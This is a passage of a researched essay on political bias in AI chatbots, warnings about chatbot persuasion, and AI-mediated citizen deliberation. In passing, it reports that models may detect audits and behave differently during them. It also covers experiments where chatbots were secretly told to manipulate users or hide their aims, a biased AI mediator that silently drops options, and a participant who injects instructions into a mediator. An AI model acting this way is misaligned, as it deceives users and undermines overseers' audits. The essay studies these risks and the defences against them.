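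*Polistemics* (2026) tested how models handle information about political parties in Germany and the Netherlands. With good information, they scored between 94% and 99% for every German party. When the information was missing, vague or contradictory, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated parties was 4.7 points for GPT, 8.3 for Claude and 11.9 for the Chinese model Qwen. The gaps came mainly from misplaced confidence and answers that didn't match the sources, while partisan language contributed little. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) advises people not to use chatbots for political advice, after tests of several leading models in February and March.

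Testing has probably changed some products. OpenAI says it designed its test to guide specific fixes. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from requests for persuasion and for humorous political stories. Neither company has shown how much of the improvement came from testing. The clearest corrections, to GPT-4o and Grok, followed user complaints.

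There is even less evidence about how bias scores affect users' choices. Harrison (2025) reports that Republicans and Democrats both perceive a left-leaning slant in popular models, and that more of them trust a model when it has been instructed to be neutral. But no published study appears to have tested whether people switch advisers after seeing a bias score.

### Who decides what is neutral

Anthropic concedes that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". An adviser could aim for the middle of public opinion, the balance of expert opinion or equal time for each party, and these goals can conflict. The Decoder warns that on some topics, giving both sides equal weight would misrepresent the scientific consensus.

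Even when a model is asked to write neutrally, where its text falls between the two sides of an issue can vary. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to write passages for, against and neutrally about 14 topics in 16 languages, then measured where the neutral passages fell between the other two. Language accounted for about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model, but random differences in wording made up 88% of all the variation.

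Flip tests avoid much of this problem because they measure consistency. A tester doesn't need to know the right policy on mergers to object when an adviser's answer depends on whether its maker is the buyer. But a consistent adviser can still be biased. A model trained to support every large technology merger would pass the flip test, and both companies would benefit.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) uses a different standard, the deliberative poll, in which a cross-section of the public studies balanced material and discusses it. Opinions tended to change in the same direction after a chatbot conversation as they did in these polls. This suggests that the models' influence was broadly healthy on those issues, if deliberative polls are a fair standard.

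Companies can also train their models for a specific test. Anthropic has published its questions and grading instructions, so a developer could improve its score without making its model fairer in other conversations. A model that recognises an audit could also behave differently during it, as Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions when they detected an official test. Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggest that models can often detect when a researcher is asking. Testers can keep some questions secret, change them regularly and imitate ordinary conversations, but this costs more and makes scores harder to compare from year to year.

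The objection most relevant to concentrated power is that a state that mandates neutrality gets to define it. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, but it also lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the "ideological dogmas" that models must not favour, so it takes a side in a political dispute while requiring neutrality. Contracts must also let the government charge a supplier for removing a model that breaks the rules. The order's requirement for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" led Democrats to fear a tilt to the right, according to Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (Axios, 2025) reported that three months after the order, it still wasn't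 clear how companies could comply.

So far the order seems to have had little effect on models' politics. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted. The Post still found a left-leaning slant in most models nearly a year after the order. But a future administration could enforce the same rule more aggressively, or define neutrality to suit itself.

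A narrower rule would give officials less discretion. The order already allows suppliers to meet part of the requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results. A law could require only that disclosure and leave others to judge whether a system is biased. Forethought recommends evaluators with different political affiliations, so that no government or party controls the verdict.

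Competition also limits what any one owner can do, because users can compare answers and leave an adviser that favours its maker. In *AI’s Political Architecture*, Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, writes that models with different political views could compete in a healthy market, or billionaires could end up controlling the new media.

Competition is less effective against slants that all the models share. Amayuelas and colleagues could partly predict each model's pattern across languages and topics from the average of the other ten. In a separate test of paired requests, they found that every model was biased in the same direction on gender, immigration and climate change. Lerner and Yvon (2026) found in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* that ten models assigned lower probability to texts by far-right and nationalist parties than to those by social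 democrats. Later tuning barely changed this, which suggests that the slant comes from the text used in initial training. That would help explain why even Arya, which Gab advertises as conservative, gave left-leaning answers far more often than right-leaning ones in the Post's test.

Comparing advisers is a better way to expose one owner's interests, but only if the owners have different interests. In Hadshar's story, most citizens use models from the two merging firms, so their advisers could all give answers that favor the merger. A tester would need at least one capable model from a company that gains nothing from the deal.

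## Warning people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them

Bias tests help regulators and careful buyers, but they do little for someone who is already talking to a biased adviser. They also don't cover chatbots that nobody expects to be neutral, such as one the merging companies in Hadshar's story might use to win over voters. A simpler defence is to warn people, while they can still argue with the chatbot, that it is trying to persuade them.

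Persuasion knowledge theory, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out in 1994, gives a reason to expect warnings to work. It holds that once people recognise an attempt to influence them, they stop treating the message as plain information and start asking what the speaker wants and where the argument is weak. A warning should therefore help only if people learn something new from it.

Notices differ in how much people can learn from them. People who see an identity label learn only that they are talking to an AI. People who see a general warning also learn that somebody can instruct a chatbot to persuade, and that its answers may be one-sided. People who see an intent disclosure learn which position the chatbot they are using is arguing for, and how.

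### Testing the label that EU law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to ensure users know they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether knowing this protects people from persuasion. In the week before the rule took effect, 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot for two to six rounds. The researchers introduced the chatbot as outreach from a campaign for the policy. They told it to argue with facts and evidence, using the instructions that had proved most persuasive in a large 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues.

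About a third of the participants saw no notice. Another third saw a card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds, and then a banner throughout the conversation. The rest saw the same card with three additions: the position the chatbot would argue for, the text of its instructions, and a statement that it had been instructed to hide its aim.

People moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale without a notice, 13.1 points with the identity label, and 6.3 points with the intent disclosure.

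Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test, which can show that a label's effect is negligible. An ordinary statistical test can't show this, because a study that is too small will also fail to find a difference. Before collecting any data, they decided to treat an effect smaller than 3.7 points in either direction as negligible. After adjusting for people's starting opinions, they estimated that the label changed persuasion by 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.0 to +2.1. The whole interval falls within the limits they had set, so the effect was negligible by their threshold. At best, the label plausibly removed 2 points of a 12.6-point shift, or about a sixth.

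People hadn't overlooked the label, since 98% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards. But they didn't need it, because 98% of the group without a label also knew that they had talked to an AI. In that group, 30% falsely remembered seeing a label.

The intent disclosure worked much as the theory predicts. People who saw it were more aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, looked harder for flaws in its arguments and found the conversation more manipulative, though they weren't significantly angrier. They also sent slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure, so they didn't escape persuasion by leaving early. The disclosure was estimated to reduce persuasion on all 60 issues.

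People may still need the Article 50(1) label where they can't tell what they are dealing with, for example in a comment thread full of fake supporters of the merger. But the label doesn't protect people from a chatbot they already recognise as one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest adding an intent disclosure, modelled on the EU's separate rules for political advertising, which don't cover chatbots. Those rules require each advertisement to state who sponsored it and, if it uses personal data to target people, how its audience was chosen.

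The experiment doesn't show which part of the intent disclosure caused its effect. Learning that a chatbot has been told to hide its aim could make anyone suspicious, and an honest campaign wouldn't give its chatbot that instruction. The researchers also chose issues on which AI had proved especially persuasive and tested only one model with one set of instructions.

### A general warning

Disclosing a chatbot's intent requires the cooperation of whoever runs it, whereas a school, a government or a browser could give a general warning about all chatbots. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants read a few sentences explaining that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate,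 and that they may stress one side of an issue.

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with xAI's Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against each person's initial view, or took a random side if that view was near the middle.

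Across both experiments, warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1%, or by 45.9% excluding the people in the second experiment who were also told which side the chatbot would take. Naming the side added almost nothing. Warnings that did so reduced the shift by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning alone.

The percentage may make the benefit sound larger than it was. The warnings cut attitude change by about 2 points, while people without a warning moved 8.4 points on average, which suggests a reduction nearer to a quarter. The two figures differ because Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage for each topic and style of argument before combining them. Some of the 8.4 points may not be persuasion, because people who give an extreme answer once often give a milder one the next time. The comparison between warned and unwarned people is still sound, because the warnings were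 assigned at random.

The warning didn't significantly reduce trust in AI overall. On a 100-point scale, trust fell by 0.8 points more among warned people than among unwarned people, and the confidence interval rules out an extra fall of more than about 2.4 points. This is reassuring because a defence that made people distrust every chatbot would also make them miss out on good advice.

### Two experiments in which labels did little

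Legislators are considering warning labels to protect people, especially minors, from the social and psychological harms of chatbots. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three such labels on 2,610 people. Each person discussed a real conflict from their life with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. One label identified the chatbot as an AI. A second warned that it might agree with people even when they were wrong, and a third added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

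The identity label again had no detectable effect. The two stronger labels made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as less objective. But people were still about as sure that they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. The results can't exclude a small benefit from the stronger labels. The experiment also didn't include a neutral chatbot, so the evidence that there was an influence to reduce comes from earlier studies.

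Shoppers were also hard to protect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot. A fifth of the catalogue, picked at random, was "sponsored". When the search engine placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. When the chatbot actively promoted them, 61.2% did. Warning people that the chatbot would promote some products, and labelling each of those products "Sponsored", reduced this to 55.5%, which wasn't a statistically significant difference.

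About 20% of people would have picked a sponsored book by chance, so the notices removed roughly a seventh of the chatbot's extra influence. Given the margins of error, the true reduction could be as large as about 12 percentage points. But a halving, like the one Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found, would be a drop of about 20 points, which is very unlikely given these results.

### Why the results differ

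| Experiment | How the chatbot influenced people | What the strongest notice revealed | Change in influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Facts and evidence about a policy | Its aim and its instructions | Cut by half |
| Orchinik and Rand | Facts or emotional appeals about politics | That chatbots can have orders to persuade, and sometimes which side this one was on | Cut by 48% |
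| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agreement with the user about a personal conflict | That it may agree with people who are wrong, and the harm this does | None detected |
| Salvi and colleagues | Promotion of certain books | That it promotes products, and which ones | Small and not significant |

Identity labels fail because they give people no new information, but that doesn't explain why the other notices fail. Shoppers did learn something from the "Sponsored" labels. Their accuracy at identifying which books the chatbot had favoured rose from 18% to 35%, yet most of them still chose a sponsored book.

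A second explanation is that people can resist an argument more easily than flattery. Someone suspicious of an argument can look for its flaws. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 15.5% of people who saw the intent disclosure openly disagreed with the chatbot, compared with 7.1% of those who saw no notice. Flattery gives people much less to dispute, and people would like it to be true. Ibrahim and colleagues found that none of their labels made people feel less understood or validated, which fits this explanation. But emotion alone doesn't seem to defeat a warning, because Orchinik and Rand found that the warning's effect didn't vary significantly across topics and styles of argument, including emotional appeals.

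The shoppers may have had less reason to resist, since a sponsored book can still be a good book. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books they had promoted, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking $1 fell by only about five percentage points. A voter who learns that the merging companies wrote a chatbot's instructions has more reason to object.

Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that a general warning may not feel personal, because people readily believe that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. That can't be the full explanation, since the general warning tested by Orchinik and Rand was no more personal and it worked. Whether a warning feels personal may matter more for flattery, where people have to accept that the chatbot is misleading them about themselves. Testing this would require putting general and personal warnings on both a chatbot that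 argues and one that flatters, which none of these experiments did.

### Warnings during the conversation

Some newer tools make warnings more specific by pointing to a particular reply. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice, for example about managing money, from a chatbot that secretly steered them towards a harmful conclusion. It used tactics such as flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority. After the chatbot's third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag appeared under each manipulative reply, and clicking on the reply revealed the manipulative phrase, the tactic and the hidden aim. People who didn't get these warnings moved 15.3 points towards the harmful conclusion, compared with 3.3 points for those who did.

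This suggests that specific notices can work even against emotional tactics, although the experiment didn't isolate flattery from the other tactics. People confronted the chatbot about its motives in fewer than one in twenty messages. More often they disputed what it had told them or asked for something more concrete, and in about 40% of messages they didn't resist at all.

Before each reply, the chatbot wrote down the tactic it would use, and the tool read this plan, which it wouldn't have outside the laboratory. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect tactics from the text alone, two researchers agreed only moderately with each other on 100 replies, and an AI classifier's labels hardly matched theirs.

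*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tests a tool that works without the manipulator's cooperation. A separate AI model reads the conversation, and an animated dog beside the chat barks when the model detects one of five tricks, such as flattery or a lopsided comparison of two hotels. In the trial, 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a work presentation. They followed 71.7% of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations without any help, and 53.7% with warnings they could dismiss.

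Making people type a response to each warning before they could continue didn't improve on this. They followed 63.0% of the recommendations, which wasn't significantly different from either of the other groups. The warnings also didn't make people better at noticing manipulation. Across all groups, 80% of participants flagged no manipulative messages. Participants flagged only 4% of the flattering messages and followed 77% of the advice that came with flattery.

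With only 30 people in each group, these figures are rough. The detector matched the experiment's script about 80% of the time, with more false alarms than missed tricks. It also had to read every message, which could let the company that runs it learn which users are easiest to steer. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore want such tools to run on the user's own device and have independent auditors.

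### Practising before the conversation

Inoculation gives people practice with weakened examples of manipulation. William McGuire developed the theory behind it in 1961, by analogy with vaccines. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a campaign that showed 90-second videos about manipulation techniques to about 5.4 million YouTube users, far more people than a laboratory can reach. The paper proposes teaching AI literacy in the same way, by having people experience AI's failures instead of only reading about them.

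Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a similar approach on 274 Americans. Some played a game in which they acted as a language model in training, choosing its next words and writing persuasive messages. The others watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money from them for no stated reason, or promoted a hotel. The players' odds of complying were 42% lower. If half of the video group had complied, about 37% of the players would have. The result only just reached statistical significance, so the true effect could be close to zero or considerably larger than this estimate.

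A different kind of training targets false claims. For *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), Guo, Ye and colleagues used AI to catalogue the persuasion strategies in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined in 51 languages. In an experiment with 749 Americans, they then taught some participants about 13 groups of strategies, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority, and had them practise spotting these in three claims. These participants also read a reminder that a persuasive claim isn't necessarily false.

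On a seven-point scale, this training increased discernment by 0.23 points compared with no training, which wasn't significant. The gain was 0.42 for claims about unfamiliar topics and close to zero for familiar ones. Average belief in true claims didn't change. The training may therefore be most useful for new claims that nobody has checked yet, such as a sudden announcement about the merger. But participants judged single claims, and a chatbot that can answer every objection is harder to resist. In the *AI Watchdog* trial, people briefed on the five tricks beforehand followed about 60% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% among people with no help, but the groups were too small to show whether the difference was real.

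### Repetition, concealment and honest persuaders

All the notices above were new to the people who saw them. If every chatbot carried one, people might come to treat it as background text and stop reading it, which *The Transparency Trap* (2026) describes as warning fatigue. The paper adds that a standard line such as "this may be inaccurate or incomplete" could backfire by making the AI seem honest. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people take longer to tune out a warning if its appearance varies. Each person in the four main experiments on notices took part in a single session, so none of the experiments tested repetition. They also didn't measure whether the protection lasted after the session.

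Operators who want to hide their aims won't disclose them, but hiding them can make a chatbot less persuasive. When Salvi and colleagues told their chatbot to promote books without being noticed, people's accuracy at identifying the promoted books fell to 9.5%. But the share who chose a sponsored book also fell, from 61.2% to 40.7%, which removed about half of the chatbot's influence beyond chance. Velez and colleagues, whose covert chatbot barely changed people's opinions in eight weeks, argue that an AI company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate. A law requiring chatbots to disclose their intent could therefore weaken the most effective kind of AI persuasion even if some operators evaded it.

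An operator could also publish a false or incomplete disclosure. The merging companies could train a chatbot to favour the deal and then truthfully show users its neutral instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and auditable for this reason, but an auditor would have to test the model as well as read its instructions. Disclosing one hidden method may not help much either. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot adapted its arguments to signals from 24 participants' heart rate and pupils. After the participants learned about this, they rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their opinions moved towards its position about as much as before. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so practice or tiredness could also have affected the results.

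Warnings could also make people ignore good advice, and the evidence so far gives some reason for concern. An automated check rated 95.7% of the claims in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment as accurate, so the intent disclosure halved the effect of mostly accurate arguments. That doesn't show that people reached worse conclusions, because a policy question may have no correct answer and accurate facts can still be one-sided. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, players of the training game also seemed less likely to give to the charity, but that part had too few people to be sure. Orchinik and Rand didn't test their warning on persuasion that does good, such as conversations that correct conspiracy beliefs.

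Disclosure may also put honest campaigners at a disadvantage. Participants who saw the intent disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. Suppose the merging companies and a consumer group each run a chatbot that moves opinion by 12 points, in opposite directions, and every voter talks to both. Suppose also that the effects add up and that disclosing a chatbot's aim halves its effect. If neither side discloses, or both do, the effects cancel out. But if only the consumer group discloses, voters end up 6 points closer to the companies' position.

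A better warning would reduce the effect of misleading arguments more than that of sound ones. Researchers could test for this by giving the same warning to people who talk to an accurate chatbot and to people who talk to a deceptive one, on questions with known answers. An obvious addition to try is the reminder, from Guo and colleagues' training, that a message meant to persuade isn't necessarily false.

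## Citizens' assemblies and AI-assisted deliberation

A citizens' assembly changes the conditions in which a whole group forms its views, whereas a warning helps one person in one conversation. Organisers choose perhaps 100 members of the public by lottery, give them time and evidence, and ask them what the government should do. In Hadshar's story, an assembly could spend several weekends on the merger, question the companies and their critics, and publish its advice before the regulator decides.

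A deliberative poll is similar, but it measures opinion and usually doesn't produce recommendations. The political scientist James Fishkin developed it in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of the public. The participants then receive balanced material, discuss the issue in moderated small groups and have a chance to question experts with competing views. A second survey of the participants shows what the public might think if it had time to study the issue.

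### Why an assembly could be harder to mislead

Someone who scrolls past a claim about a proposed merger has little reason to check it, because one opinion among millions hardly affects the outcome. A member of a citizens' assembly has much more influence and several days to deliberate. Members also hear both sides, so someone is likely to challenge a misleading claim before the vote. Random selection keeps out fake supporters, as it does in a survey.

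These advantages involve a trade-off that Fishkin calls a trilemma. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that it is hard to include everyone, treat everyone equally and have people think carefully at the same time. Elections do well on inclusion and equality, while assemblies do well on equality and careful thought but leave out nearly everybody.

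A small group can differ from the public by chance. If 55% of the public opposes a merger, opponents will be a minority in a random group of 100 about 13% of the time, and in a group of 500 about 1% of the time. A small group is also easier to sway. A campaign to swing a national vote has to reach millions of people, but changing six minds would reverse a 55 to 45 vote in an assembly. Between sessions, some members may go home and ask a biased AI adviser to explain the evidence.

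### Where an interested party could interfere

| Step | What happens | How the merging companies could interfere | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Organisers invite people at random and balance those who accept by age, region and so on | Discourage critics from accepting | Compare members' opinions with the public's at the start |
| Briefing | Experts and advocates present evidence | Supply friendly experts or keep a topic off the agenda | Let both sides review the material |
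| Discussion | Moderators lead small groups | Influence the moderators, or the AI system that replaces them | Rotate moderators and keep records |
| Recommendation | Members draft proposals and vote | Shape the wording or the list of options | Let members add options and publish dissents |
| Government response | Ministers accept, change or reject the proposals | Lobby ministers in private | Require a public reply with reasons by a set date |

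The government is an interested party too, and it usually writes the question. An assembly asked "What conditions should apply to the merger?" can't easily recommend blocking it, even with balanced experts and honest moderators.

### What deliberation changes

Studies cited in *DeliberationBench* found that people who take part in deliberative polls learn about the issue, and that their average opinions often shift substantially. People from opposing parties can also move closer together on complicated policy questions, though this is less likely on symbolic issues tied to people's identities.

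Discussion doesn't always push like-minded people to extremes. *Deliberation and Polarization* reports a laboratory experiment in which 216 people divided real money between themselves and a refugee organisation. Discussion moved groups towards a fair split, including groups whose members had started with similar views.

Citizens' assemblies have a less consistent record. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports that in earlier research, assemblies sometimes brought opinions together and sometimes drove them apart, and led to both better and worse decisions. This research supports the idea that members become better informed, but most of it studied deliberation that nobody was trying to corrupt, so it is only indirect evidence that members would resist a well-funded campaign.

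Governments sometimes act on the results. In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The panel favoured finishing them, and the government resumed construction. A 2020 OECD review included follow-up data on 55 deliberative processes. In about three-quarters of them, the authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations.

That figure may overstate how many recommendations governments accept, because they have more reason to publish a follow-up when they have accepted some. It also counts every recommendation equally, so a government could reject a proposal to block a merger, accept nine minor proposals about it, and still score 90%. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate assembly "without filter", but he immediately rejected three of the 149, and the government later weakened others.

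### How the Habermas Machine works

Assemblies are expensive, and a discussion becomes unmanageable with too many people. Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator that might ease both problems and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each person in a group of about five privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and the participants don't talk to one another.

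One language model then drafts group statements, for example 32, meant to express what the members have in common. A second model reads each member's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings using a voting rule and shows the group the top drafts. Members rank these themselves and criticise the winner in writing. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements, repeats the simulated election, and lets the members choose from the results.

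The voting rule matters because the draft with the most first places may not be the best compromise. Suppose the system has three drafts about the merger, and predicts these rankings for five people:

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Block it | Allow it with conditions | Allow it |
| 2 | Allow it | Allow it with conditions | Block it |
| 1 | Allow it with conditions | Allow it | Block it |

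"Allow it with conditions" is the first choice of only one person. But three of the five people prefer it to blocking the merger, and three prefer it to allowing the merger outright, so it wins both head-to-head contests. If one draft beats every other in this way, the Schulze method, which the 2026 paper gives as an example of a suitable rule, always picks it. The method also stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which is useful when a model can produce dozens of them.

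The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a member of the group who had received some training and could earn a large bonus. People preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators weren't professionals, and they couldn't revise their statements after criticism.

In the main experiments, 1,692 people took part in groups that each discussed three questions. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, but didn't change in a separate set of 75 groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. When a human mediator's statement won, however, views converged about as much as they did with the AI mediator. The benefit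 may come from any mediator who consults people privately and proposes a compromise.

The team also ran a virtual assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population. Participants discussed nine questions over three one-hour sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinion on Brexit didn't change. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that slanted statements from the machine had caused the shifts.

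This assembly heard no expert testimony, and the machine doesn't check facts. If all five members of a group had read the false claim that foreign regulators had approved the merger, the machine could include that claim in its statement of their common ground. It finds what people agree on, so it can't replace expert testimony.

### How Polis finds agreement

Polis, an online consultation tool, works with far larger groups. Participants write short statements themselves and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They can't reply to one another, which removes the usual way quarrels start. Software then groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports, much as bridging does for notes on social media.

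One way to score a statement is to multiply together the share of each group that agrees with it. Suppose 1,000 people vote on the merger and fall into groups of 800 and 200.

| Statement | Agreement in the large group | Agreement in the small group | Agreement overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The merger will create jobs" | 95% | 20% | 80% | 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 |
| "The companies should publish their plans first" | 75% | 70% | 74% | 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.53 |

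A simple count would rank the jobs statement first, but the group score ranks the statement about publishing plans higher. The score protects a minority from being outvoted, but in a consultation open to anyone, an operator with enough fake accounts could form its own group and drive down the score of any statement it disliked.

Taiwan used Polis in 2015 when it was deciding how to regulate Uber. The tool shows where people agree by having them vote on separate statements. Tessler and colleagues point out that these votes can miss the reasoning behind the statements, which people may need to understand before they can settle a disagreement.

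### Trials in 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments have mostly tested AI as a facilitator in live conversations. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest success. In the experiment, 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information the others lacked, and it pointed each of them to a different candidate, so a group had to pool its information to find the best one.

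Some groups had an AI facilitator that summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and argued for an alternative when people agreed too quickly. It wasn't told which candidate was best. Groups with the facilitator chose the best candidate 57% of the time (52 of 92), compared with 33% (15 of 46) for groups without it. Messaging members privately worked as well as addressing the whole group. Assemblies face a similar problem when only one member knows something important and doesn't mention it, though a question about a merger rarely has a single correct answer.

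An AI participant can also raise arguments that the other participants have missed. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes two trials in which a bot added new arguments to ten-minute discussions of AI in healthcare. The bot widened the range of arguments even when people knew it was an AI.

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people, in groups of three, to divide donations between charities. AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, perhaps because most groups without one already agreed closely. People still preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it had included everyone. In the transcripts, however, members' shares of the conversation were about as unequal with a facilitator as without one. An organiser who relied on a satisfaction survey would therefore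 wrongly conclude that the facilitator had made the discussion fairer.

No independent team appears to have repeated the Habermas Machine experiments. In a 2025 letter in *Science*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg questioned how to interpret them. According to a summary by the research group MINT, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they suggested that people may have trusted the machine because it seemed objective, without understanding the choices its designers had made.

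### The argument that AI should facilitate and not decide

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues for a limited role for AI, in which people still supply the arguments and reach the conclusions. AI's three main jobs would be to ask people to explain their own views before they meet others, to sort and summarise thousands of contributions, and to keep the discussion civil and balanced. These jobs normally need trained staff, so automating them makes large deliberations affordable.

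They stop there because much of the value of deliberation comes from doing it. People who have had to justify their views and listen to others may understand the issue better and accept a result they didn't want. If an AI system produced the same recommendation without them, they would gain neither benefit. They might also lose practice in forming their own opinions, which is another example of the problem of cognitive offloading.

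The paper therefore distinguishes AI that finds agreement among statements people have written from AI that writes the agreement itself. Polis clearly belongs to the first kind, which is the safe one. The Habermas Machine is harder to classify, since a model writes the statements but people rank and criticise them. *Habermolt* (2026) goes much further and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because people have limited attention for reading and writing.

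Some evidence suggests that such stand-ins would misrepresent people's views. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) recreated the South Korean poll with AI agents based on the survey answers of 498 real participants. Among the real participants who had chosen a side at the start, 57% wanted to finish the reactors, while the share among the simulated ones ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model. The simulations also failed to reproduce how the panel's opinions later changed.

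Enríquez and colleagues say their evidence shows that parts of AI-assisted deliberation can work in carefully designed settings, but not that they already work reliably in real use. They describe their position as a claim about what AI developers should build. Pei and Pentland also helped to create deliberation.io, one of the platforms the paper recommends.

### Who controls the mediator

A mediator can steer a group even when people cast the final vote. In the example with three drafts, suppose the mediator's owner wants the merger approved and trains the model never to propose conditions. The group then has to choose between blocking the merger and allowing it, and allowing it wins by three votes to two. Nobody has tampered with a vote, and the members don't know that a draft was left out. They could use their criticisms to ask for conditions, but a biased model could write that option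 badly.

The best evidence that a biased moderator can change a decision comes from research on human moderators. Vreeland and Spada (2010) had 107 students discuss the writing and exam requirements for their class in groups of about five, then vote. Some moderators, chosen at random, stayed neutral, while others made a few remarks in favour of one option. These remarks substantially affected the vote. In the published version, *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Spada and Vreeland (2013) warn that interest groups could hijack real community decisions this way.

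Nobody appears to have run the same experiment with a deliberately biased AI mediator. The closest result comes from the charity experiment, where one AI facilitator, without being instructed to, reduced the Global Fund for Women's share by 5.5 percentage points compared with groups that had no facilitator. Parisi and colleagues think facilitators gave unusual proposals extra weight by repeating them in summaries. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance and they looked at nine charities, so the exact figure needs confirmation. But participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitators shifted the money.

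A slanted briefing could be just as effective. One-sided AI summaries moved readers' attitudes in the experiment with mock search pages, but those readers couldn't question opposing experts or discuss the topic with anyone. Assembly members could do both, and it isn't clear whether anyone has tested a deliberately slanted briefing on them.

Participants can attack the mediator as well. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) gives the example of a participant in a debate on Scottish independence who, instead of submitting an opinion, instructs the AI system to explain the benefits of leaving the United Kingdom. A subtler participant could exaggerate an opinion to pull the compromise towards it. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine relies on the assumption that people are sincere, and that its behaviour is hard to predict when they aren't.

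Organisers could run two AI mediators from companies with no stake in the merger and compare their drafts. They could also publish every draft and predicted ranking with the names removed, and let members correct predictions about themselves. Tessler and colleagues suggest allowing these corrections partly because the model may misread people who write in non-standard English. These checks cost little compared with an assembly, but the published experiments don't show how well they would expose a mediator built to deceive.

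### Whether summaries keep minority views

The Habermas Machine gave minority opinions at least proportional weight in the statements it wrote for small groups. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the criticism round.

Summaries of large groups' opinions do worse. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 18 language models summarise 1,000 Americans' opinions on tariffs, and another 1,000 on how AI had changed their lives. A scoring model trained on human ratings then estimated how well each summary represented each person's opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every language model's summaries scored lower for people who believed that most Americans disagreed with them. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The scoring model agreed only moderately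 with human raters, so the direction of the gap is more trustworthy than its size.

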